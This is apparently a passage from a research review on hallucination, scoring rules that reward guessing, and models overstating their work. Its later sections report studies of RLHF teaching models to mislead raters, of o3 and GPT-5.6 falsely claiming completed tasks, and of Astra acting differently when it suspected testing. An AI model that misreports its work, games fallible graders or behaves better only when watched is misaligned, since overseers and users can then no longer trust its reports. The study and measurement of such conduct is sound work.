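For birthdays, $m$ is 364. With a billion examples, the two middle terms come to about one percentage point, so the 20% becomes 19% minus $\delta$.

Even so, errors are not inevitable in a finished product, since a model that always said "I don't know" would never be wrong. Such a model would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but post-training does not have to preserve that calibration.

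The birthday result also covers only facts that follow no pattern, and most precision-heavy work doesn't depend on such facts. The quantities on an invoice are in the model's input, and multiplication follows rules. Another example in Kalai and colleagues is closer to this kind of work. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, spelled the word out and found one. The word's tokens include "EEP" and "SEE", which makes counting letters hard until the model writes them out. Going through the letters fixed the error without any new knowledge.

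### Why right-or-wrong tests favour a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know". But most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ points on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has a chance of being right. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

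Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which test expert knowledge, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer could outscore an honest "I don't know". The sample is small and hand-picked, but developers cited these tests when they released models.

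OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy than a small version of GPT-5 but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested both models again, once with the plain questions and once with an instruction to make a best guess.

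| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published comparison | GPT-5 mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Published comparison | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| New run, plain questions | GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| New run, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| New run, told to guess | GPT-5 mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| New run, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

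Once both models were guessing, GPT-5 mini was the more accurate. Its lower score on the plain questions came from holding back.

Without the instruction, the model mostly left unanswered the questions it would have got wrong. The instruction raised the share of questions it answered by about 62 percentage points, of which 6 were right answers and 56 were wrong. Only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave before.

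The weak point in this step is the link between benchmarks and behaviour. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so whatever raises the score spreads. That is plausible, but they don't test it. GPT-5 mini is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that this pressure decides how models behave. It abstains on half of these questions, yet OpenAI released it while the usual benchmarks were still graded by accuracy.

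The evidence that right-or-wrong rewards have this effect is stronger when developers use them directly in training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. The models soon almost never abstained.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence level $t$ and score answers as follows.

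| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Right | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong | $-\dfrac{t}{1-t}$ |

An answer with probability $q$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.)

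Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer and $t$ is 0.75. Guessing earns $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points on average, so the model should abstain. The same guess earns +0.6 on average under plain accuracy scoring.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues propose that the question itself should state the penalty, and that developers should apply this to the main benchmarks instead of creating another specialist test. How cautious a model should be depends on the penalty, so there is no single right level of caution when the penalty is hidden. If the question states it, one model can do well at every setting by changing how readily it answers.

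They tried this on SimpleQA with four models current in early 2026. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score, told that errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
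| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When no rule was stated, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer watching only accuracy would leave it out. When the rule was stated, the safeguard helped every time. However, the gains in the "told to guess" column came from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers.

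The models generally abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but stating the rule was not enough to make them careful. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

### What a check is worth under each rule

Kalai and colleagues compare guessing with abstaining, but we can also apply their formula to checking, which they don't do. Suppose a model answers whether or not it checks, and checking raises its accuracy from 70% to 90%.

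| Scoring | Without the check | With the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Errors cost 3 ($t = 0.75$) | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In general, the penalty multiplies the value of a gain in accuracy by $1/(1-t)$, which is 4 here. For the 60-line invoice, where a check raised the chance of a flawless result from 55% to 94%, the check is worth 0.39 points under plain accuracy and 1.56 under the penalty. These figures slightly overstate the penalty's effect, because a model that is only 70% sure should abstain and score 0. Compared with abstaining, the first check is worth 0.6, which is still three times its value under plain accuracy.

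The contrast is sharper for a check that can find an error but not correct it. If a page of the purchase order is missing, for example, the model can discover that it has no basis for a verdict but can't work out the right one. Suppose such a check exposes every wrong answer, 30% of the total, and the model abstains on those. Plain accuracy stays at 0.7, because an abstention scores no better than an error. With a 3-point penalty for each error, the check raises the score from −0.2 to 0.7. Accuracy scoring therefore doesn't reward a model for looking for gaps that it can only report.

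For ordinary checks, however, accuracy scoring does reward checking. A check that raises a model's chance of being right from 70% to 90% adds 0.2 points to its expected score, so a model trained only for accuracy should do it if checking took no extra time or tokens. Something else must explain why models skip such checks. The gain in score may be too small to justify the time or tokens used. The grader may be unable to tell a checked answer from an unchecked one, as can happen with human preference ratings. Or the model's confidence in its first answer may be so high that the expected gain from checking is small.

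### Whether models can tell when they are unsure

A penalty can make a model abstain at the right times only if the model has an internal signal of how likely it is to be right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have such a signal and use it.

Researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They first required each model to pick an option and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

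GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to choose. Its confidence was informative: given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 90% of the time. Confidence also predicted which questions it would decline far better than the difficulty of the question or its wording did. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. (That figure partly reflects the prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In fact every question had one.)

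GPT-4o made poor use of this signal, though. When allowed to abstain, it got 30.0% of the questions right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Comparing the two rounds suggests that it would have got roughly 60% of the declined questions right. A rule that rejected its least confident answers should have raised accuracy much more.

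To test whether confidence affects how often a model abstains, the researchers altered the confidence of Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between the model's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that the signal affects behaviour. But the researchers defined "high confidence" as a wide margin between the model's best option and the option to abstain, so part of what they adjusted may have been the tendency to abstain.

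The researchers also told models to abstain below a stated confidence threshold, and varied the threshold. The models adjusted, but Gemma did so reliably only after the researchers tried 20 wordings of the instruction and picked the most effective one. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on just 4% of questions. So a model may not act on a usable signal, at least in the case of these older models.

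The signal can also track the wrong thing, since the circuit that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to whether a name is familiar. When the researchers artificially switched on its "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, whom the model didn't know, it stopped declining to answer and consistently claimed that he plays chess. Familiarity is a reasonable guide to whether a model knows a basketball player's sport, but a bad one to whether line 47 of an invoice matches the order. A familiar supplier and a standard layout might leave a model just as confident whether or not it had compared the two documents.

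Asking a model for its confidence doesn't avoid the problem. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models as having limited ability to score their own answers without specific training, especially after post-training and when they write out their reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the probabilities did, although it helped predict when a model would abstain.

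### Whether penalties make answers incomplete

If scoring deducts points for errors, a model can avoid losing any by writing less. An audit that includes only high-confidence findings could look flawless but be nearly useless.

Santillana (2026) measured this in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, using data from Formula 1 races. Models had to explain decisions such as when a driver changed tyres. Because the race data are complete, a program can list every fact a good explanation should include and measure recall as well as precision.

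In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 was the most precise of the six models, with 89% of its claims supported. But it stated only 46% of the relevant facts and came last when the test combined both measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less precise, at 82%, but covered 84% of the facts and came first. Grok made about four claims per explanation and Claude about twelve.

When told to state every fact they could support, five models' average recall fell from 60% to 47%, and only two models improved.

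The objection is sound against any test that measures precision alone. It has less force against a penalty for errors, for two reasons. Nobody had trained these models under such a penalty for the test, so their omissions don't show what a penalty would do. And precision doesn't always come at the expense of coverage: in English, Grok's precision was almost the same, at 88%, and it covered 84% of the facts. (A content filter had removed about a third of the English cases, so the two languages aren't strictly comparable.)

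The proposed rule also rewards coverage if the grader applies it to each item. On the 60-line invoice, with a 3-point penalty for each error, a report that gives correct verdicts on 28 lines and omits the rest has perfect precision and scores 28. A report that covers all 60 lines and gets two wrong has 97% precision and scores $58 - 6 = 52$. Grading the report as a whole is risky because one wrong line can fail the entire report, while omitted lines carry no penalty.

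### Training with the penalty

Several groups have used such scores as training rewards. Wei and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model was given retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
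| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward with abstention at 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Both rewards made the model more accurate. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, allowing abstention lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. That is an improvement whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one. On MuSiQue, a harder set of questions, right answers fell further, from 26.1% to 15.0%.

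A fixed penalty for wrong answers suits only one level of risk. A bank and a pub quiz need different penalties, and ideally the user could state the level of risk in the request. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to follow such an instruction. They put Kalai and colleagues' rule in the prompt, varied the confidence threshold $t$ at random and used the matching penalty in the reward. This failed because the model refused about as often whatever $t$ was, and it refused too much even when $t$ was 0 and wrong answers carried no penalty.

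What worked was to have the model state a confidence $c$ with each answer and leave the decision to a simple rule outside the model, which withholds the answer if $c$ is below $t$. One version of the reward was $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the average reward is

$$2cq - c^2$$

which is highest when $c = q$, so the model does best by stating its real chances. A small model trained in this way on mathematics was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. Knowing one's limits seems to be a partly separate skill from knowing facts.

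*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) later explained why the direct method had failed. The usual training method samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. If wrong answers earn −9 instead, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the division cancels the larger penalty and the adjusted rewards are again +1 and −1. The size of the penalty has an effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those were rare.

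He and colleagues dropped the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high values of $t$ as training went on, because the huge penalties there made training unstable. A single model then adjusted to the user's setting. As $t$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer everything, it was nearly as accurate as a model trained with the ordinary reward.

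The 81% is still short of the 90% target at the highest setting, and the average includes a much worse result on SimpleQA, where the training helped least and the model most needed to abstain. The model knew only about 5% of the SimpleQA answers, so it should have declined nearly all the questions at any demanding setting. Instead, averaged over the settings, its accuracy fell 38 points short of the target, compared with 39 after ordinary training and 45 for a model that was always wrong.

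These experiments used fairly small models and questions with short, known answers. They show that changing the reward can make a model decline to answer more often and more selectively. They did not test whether penalising errors makes an agent open more of the files it is given.

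## How raters and automatic graders reward answers that look finished

Exam-style scoring needs an answer key, which audits and code reviews often lack. Developers instead ask people to judge the model's answers, or train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge them. A grader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model did the work the answer describes.

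Suppose a model in training writes four reports on the 60-line invoice. In two of them, it checks every line and says so. In the third, it checks 20 lines but says it checked all 60. In the fourth, it checks 20 lines and admits it. If nothing in the reports looks wrong, the grader might give the first three 1 point each and the fourth 0.6 for being incomplete. The group's average is 0.9, so training reinforces the false report as much as the two honest, complete ones (+0.1) and discourages only the candid one (−0.3). This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

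The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Checking 600 lines takes about ten times as much work as checking 60, but writing "I checked every line" takes the same few tokens for both. False claims also become harder to catch. If exactly one of $n$ lines is wrong and the grader rechecks six at random, the chance of finding it is $6/n$, which is 10% for 60 lines and 1% for 600.

### Raters who trust an assertive tone

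By 2023 there was evidence that raters give too little weight to factual errors. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers assess 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, and another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

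The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, and compared the crowdworkers' verdicts with their own more careful checks. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also marked unsure answers as factually wrong more often than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in them. (The unsure answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

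Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Good answers may come across as assertive, which could partly explain the correlation, so the experiment with hidden instructions is better evidence of bias. The candid report on the invoice would be rated lower both for declining part of the job and for sounding less confident.

### Training a model on approval

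In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after training on this kind of judgment. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests. This imitated human graders, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

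The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the results. Readers had three minutes per answer, students had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts by raters | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
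| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training in any of the three cases. With the first reward, raters were wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, which is worse than chance. The trained model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, but still failed more thorough tests.

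Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after training, so their result is good evidence that rewarding approval can make wrong answers more convincing. The models were small even for 2024, and people had only three minutes to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. But a manager who reads an agent's one-page brief on 240 files has even less chance of catching an error. The experiment doesn't show that training on approval makes models check less, because the models had no files to open and no checks to report.

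### Models that stopped avoiding questions

In a third early study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a trend across generations of models. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, cities, science and reformatting information, with 15 wordings for each subject. The researchers sorted the replies into correct, wrong and avoidant.

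Larger models with more post-training got more questions right. They also avoided far fewer questions (GPT-4 avoided almost none), and wrong answers replaced many of the non-answers. Avoidance rarely increased with difficulty, though it would if models were declining the questions they couldn't answer. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, and were reliable only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking is simple.

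Much of the early models' "avoidance" was text that didn't answer the question, so it doesn't show that they were more honest or cautious. Teaching a model to answer a sum instead of producing irrelevant text is an improvement, even if some of the answers are wrong. Explicit admissions of ignorance made up a larger share of the avoidance after post-training, though not consistently, and not by enough to offset the overall drop.

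The trend can also be reversed. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same problems in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-5 mini has since left more than half of the SimpleQA questions unanswered.

### Readers who stop saying "I don't know"

The models in those experiments are obsolete, but more recent work confirms that a ready answer has a strong effect on people. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person answered six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could also get advice from a model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong.

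In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those with access to it declined 3%. Across the conditions with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants' average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Because the advice was wrong by design, the fall in accuracy isn't an estimate of the harm that AI advice does in general.

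Three of the experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a confidence level of 0.5. In the experiment that reminded people of this rule before every question, those without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, which leaves 32% wrong. Those with AI declined 8% and got 16% right, which leaves 76% wrong. Their average results per question, in cents, were therefore

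$$10 \times (0.27 - 0.32) = -0.5 \qquad\qquad 10 \times (0.16 - 0.76) = -6$$

Participants with AI would have lost far less by declining every question. The money led them to ask for advice less often and get more answers right than participants with AI who had nothing at stake, but it came nowhere near restoring their willingness to say "I don't know".

Even when the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results, the share of questions that participants declined with no money at stake fell from 35% to 1%.

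Raters may be open to the same influence. A rater who was unsure whether line 47 of an invoice was correct might become sure after reading a confident verdict, and then reward the model for it. This is a guess, because the participants were answering questions, not grading answers.

### o3 and the missing images

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on that model's training and safety tests, describes how o3, an earlier reasoning model that OpenAI had released to the public, sometimes reported actions it hadn't taken or tasks it hadn't completed. In one test, researchers removed all the images from a set of questions about images. In 87% of its responses, o3 misled the user instead of stating that the image was missing.

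OpenAI suggests that models may learn during training to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning shows doubt, because "successful attempts garner a high reward". This matches the mechanism in the invoice example, but it is an explanation, not an experimental result.

To remedy this, the researchers gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. Some coding tasks required network access that the model didn't have. In other tasks, they disabled a web-browsing tool or removed something essential from the request, such as an image. The table compares o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

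| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading responses on coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Misleading responses with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Misleading responses about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

GPT-5 improved most on the first three tests, which closely resemble the situations it trained on. It improved much less on AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish how much of the improvement came from the remedy.

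Deception also seems to have fallen somewhat in ordinary use. OpenAI used a monitor to check the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations chosen to represent real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. These figures are rough, because the monitor misses some deception, flags some honest responses, and counts minor cases along with serious ones.

Rewarding a model for admitting failure on impossible tasks may not teach it to admit that it left a possible task unfinished. For example, a model can learn to report a broken tool without learning to report that it stopped after 41 of 100 files. Every review in OverclaimBench could be completed, and OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in at least 90% of the reviews they left incomplete.

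### Testing for false claims before release

Developers now check for this behaviour before releasing a model. OpenAI repeated its deception tests for GPT-5.4 and added tests for two behaviours it had seen in GPT-5.1, including using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". The companies run these checks in-house, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking models from different companies.

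OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a coding test that counts false claims about completed actions, tool access, verification or ongoing background work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims about four times as often as Astra. In a second test, where a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports and ran both tests without the instructions that discourage such reports in its own products, so the results don't show how often users will see them.

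For a more realistic comparison, OpenAI had both models write the final turn of 54,218 past conversations from its own staff's use of Codex. A monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of Sol's. OpenAI says this misbehaviour often involves overstating confidence or success. The figures also include other problems, such as searching for passwords, so the rate of false claims alone must be lower.

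Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tested Astra separately for strategic deception, found such signs in 41–51% of samples at the two highest effort settings. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about how well aligned the model is, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing.

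### Two explanations for false reports

Training may teach models to make false reports, because an unsupported claim scores well when the grader can't tell that it's unsupported. Greenblatt (April 2026), as summarised by Smyth and colleagues, describes agents that oversell incomplete work because they optimise for "apparent success" rather than actual success or honesty. Smyth and colleagues also cite Højmark and colleagues (2026) for evidence that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes making them less honest.

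The other possibility is that the model learned its goal from tasks on which its claims to have finished were almost always true. Most training tasks may be short enough to finish, so an honest grader would usually reward such claims. The model may then learn to say it has finished whether or not it has. For example, it might report that it has reviewed 500 files when it has checked only some of them. This could happen even if training never rewarded a false claim.

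Telling an agent that a grader will compare its report with its log would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that has learned to satisfy graders should make fewer false claims when it expects the grader to catch them, while an agent acting out of habit should change much less. Any mention of checking might make an agent more careful, so the experiment would need a control, such as telling other agents that a colleague will rely on the report.

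A more decisive experiment would train a model only on short tasks, with a grader that reads the whole log and never rewards a false claim, and then test it on long ones. If the model still claimed to have finished work it hadn't done, rewards for false claims couldn't be the cause. If it accurately reported what it hadn't finished, the first explanation would become more likely.

OpenAI found that Astra sometimes reasoned about how graders would score or monitor it, and that this became slightly more common during training, though the change varied between sets of tasks. This shows that models can take graders into account, but OpenAI didn't link the reasoning to false claims of completion. Models might also consider graders without writing it down, since OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

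The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If graders are rewarding appearances, developers should give them the log. If models are carrying over a habit from short tasks, training should include more long tasks on which they are likely to leave gaps, and reward them for listing those gaps correctly. Training on impossible tasks partly addresses both causes, because it rewards models for admitting they couldn't finish and stops rewarding them for sounding finished. Its apparent success with GPT-5 therefore fits either explanation.

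Nobody has yet shown that either process causes agents to skip checks. Wen and colleagues changed the reward and measured how convincing the answers became, while Smyth and colleagues counted unread files but didn't vary the training. An agent might skip files for another reason, such as pressure in training to use fewer tokens, and rewards for finished-looking work might affect only what it writes afterwards. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same agent, one with a grader given only the report and the other with a grader also given the log, and counting how many files each opens.

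## Asking a model to check its own answer

A model can check its own answer in three ways, and the evidence differs for each. A reasoning model often goes back over an answer without being asked, which researchers call reflection. A user can read the answer and then ask the model to double-check it. The user can also include a checking procedure in the original request, such as comparing each line of an invoice with the purchase order before giving a verdict.

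### Reflection that confirms the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after they first reached an answer. Each model produced 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics tests. A separate model marked every line of their working that contained a possible final answer. The researchers counted each stretch of text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

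Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. On the easy problems, they reached an answer early and then kept going over it.

These percentages make reflection look less useful than it is. Most first answers were right, so the models were correct to keep them. A model may also fix an answer once and then confirm it five times, which makes the fix look rare. A more informative measure is how often reflection corrects a wrong answer. In two small models that Kang and colleagues had trained to reason, the answer after a wrong one was right about 4–6% of the time.

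Even rare fixes can add up. Across the eight models, final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers. When the researchers stopped one of the models, Qwen3-8B, at its first answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Its error rate therefore rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, which suggests that the later reflections had been preventing about one error in five. (Some of the loss may have come from stopping the model too soon, because a small program had to guess when it had reached an answer.)

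The study also leaves out checks that a model makes before it reaches an answer, so the results apply only to reviewing a complete answer. If a model corrects a slip halfway through a calculation, Kang and colleagues count that as ordinary reasoning.

Their training experiments help explain why reflection improves accuracy so little. Models trained on solutions with more reflection became about 4 points more accurate, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Training on examples of successful corrections didn't make models better at correcting themselves. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers, raising their accuracy by 4.6 points in one model and 7.7 in another, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.3 points or less. A reward for the right final answer doesn't depend on how the model reached it, and answering correctly the first time seems easier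 to learn than correcting a mistake.

### Checks that repeat the same reasoning

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, print an example of an empty confirmation. The model had to count the ways to arrange three maths books and five English books on a shelf, keeping each subject together. Its working text reaches $6 \times 3! \times 5! = 4{,}320$ and adds "Yes, that's correct." It isn't. The two groups can stand in only two orders, so the answer is

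$$2 \times 3! \times 5! = 1{,}440$$

(The published text is abridged, so the model may have caught the mistake elsewhere.)

Passages in which a model reflects on its answer often begin with "wait". Liu and colleagues blocked the word whenever the model gave it a low probability, meaning that the model could have either reflected or moved on. The output of five models became 8–19% shorter, and their accuracy hardly changed, so many of the blocked passages must have contributed very little to accuracy. The word "wait" in a model's working is therefore weak evidence that the model checked anything.

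Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found the same weakness in the checks that two reasoning models made after answering mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected five wrong answers, but only in their format. QwQ's checks corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning, so they were likely to repeat any mistake in it.

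One of the better reflections in their data shows what most of the others lacked. DeepSeek-R1 was solving a problem about a four-sided figure with an area of 288 inside a triangle, but the coordinates it was using gave the whole triangle an area of only 81. The model worked out that the coordinates came from code for drawing the diagram, which wasn't to scale, and started again without them. Repeating the calculation would have given 81 again.

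The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Chen and colleagues report that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, was better at monitoring its own work, so current models may do better than the ones studied here.

### Conflicting results on whether to stop

Reasoning models sometimes solve a problem and then solve it again in a different way. *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first solution with later ones for five models on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and a set of difficult science questions. Depending on the model and the test, later solutions corrected a wrong answer in 0.9–7.1% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 13.0–21.2%.

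These percentages leave out every case in which the first and later solutions were both right, so the chance that another attempt will replace a right answer with a wrong one must be lower than 21.2%. They do include every case in which the first solution was wrong, so we can work out how often later solutions corrected it. The rate was between 1% and 8%, similar to the 4–6% that Kang and colleagues found.

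Both studies tested Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, but their results conflict on whether the model should have stopped at its first answer. Jiang and colleagues found that later solutions did harm about three times as often as they helped. But when Kang and colleagues stopped the model at its first answer, its score fell from 70.8% to 65.0%.

The two studies' results may differ partly because the studies define the first attempt differently. Kang and colleagues cut the model off at the first line containing an answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues' first solution can include some reflection. If that explains the difference, a quick review of an answer is worthwhile, but not starting again from scratch, though neither study tested this directly.

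### Asking for a second look

A request to double-check usually gives the model no new evidence. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to review their answers to reasoning problems and try again. Without outside feedback, their accuracy generally fell. Some earlier experiments found that self-correction helped, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, and users don't normally have those answers.

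The later results for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ suggest that training models to reason didn't remove this weakness, at least at first. Asking a model to check its answer can also do harm, because a question like "are you sure?" hints that something is wrong, and the model may respond by changing a right answer.

A model may not fix an error even when told about it. Jiang and colleagues inserted remarks into Qwen3-8B's working text to signal an error near the start. While the model was still on its first solution, it corrected the error 67.1% of the time. In nearly all the other cases it made what they call a fake correction, changing the wording but continuing with the same faulty reasoning. During later solutions, 64.2% of the responses were fake corrections and 31.1% were refusals, leaving about 5% that fixed the error. This was one small model, but the result suggests that the best time to check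 a step is soon after taking it, before more work depends on it.

A more demanding request may work better. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the working text after the first wrong answer and told the model, with examples, to reflect more deeply. It had to find the cause of the error, consider what would have happened if it had chosen differently, and adjust its strategy. This corrected 43 of the 62 answers, or 69%.

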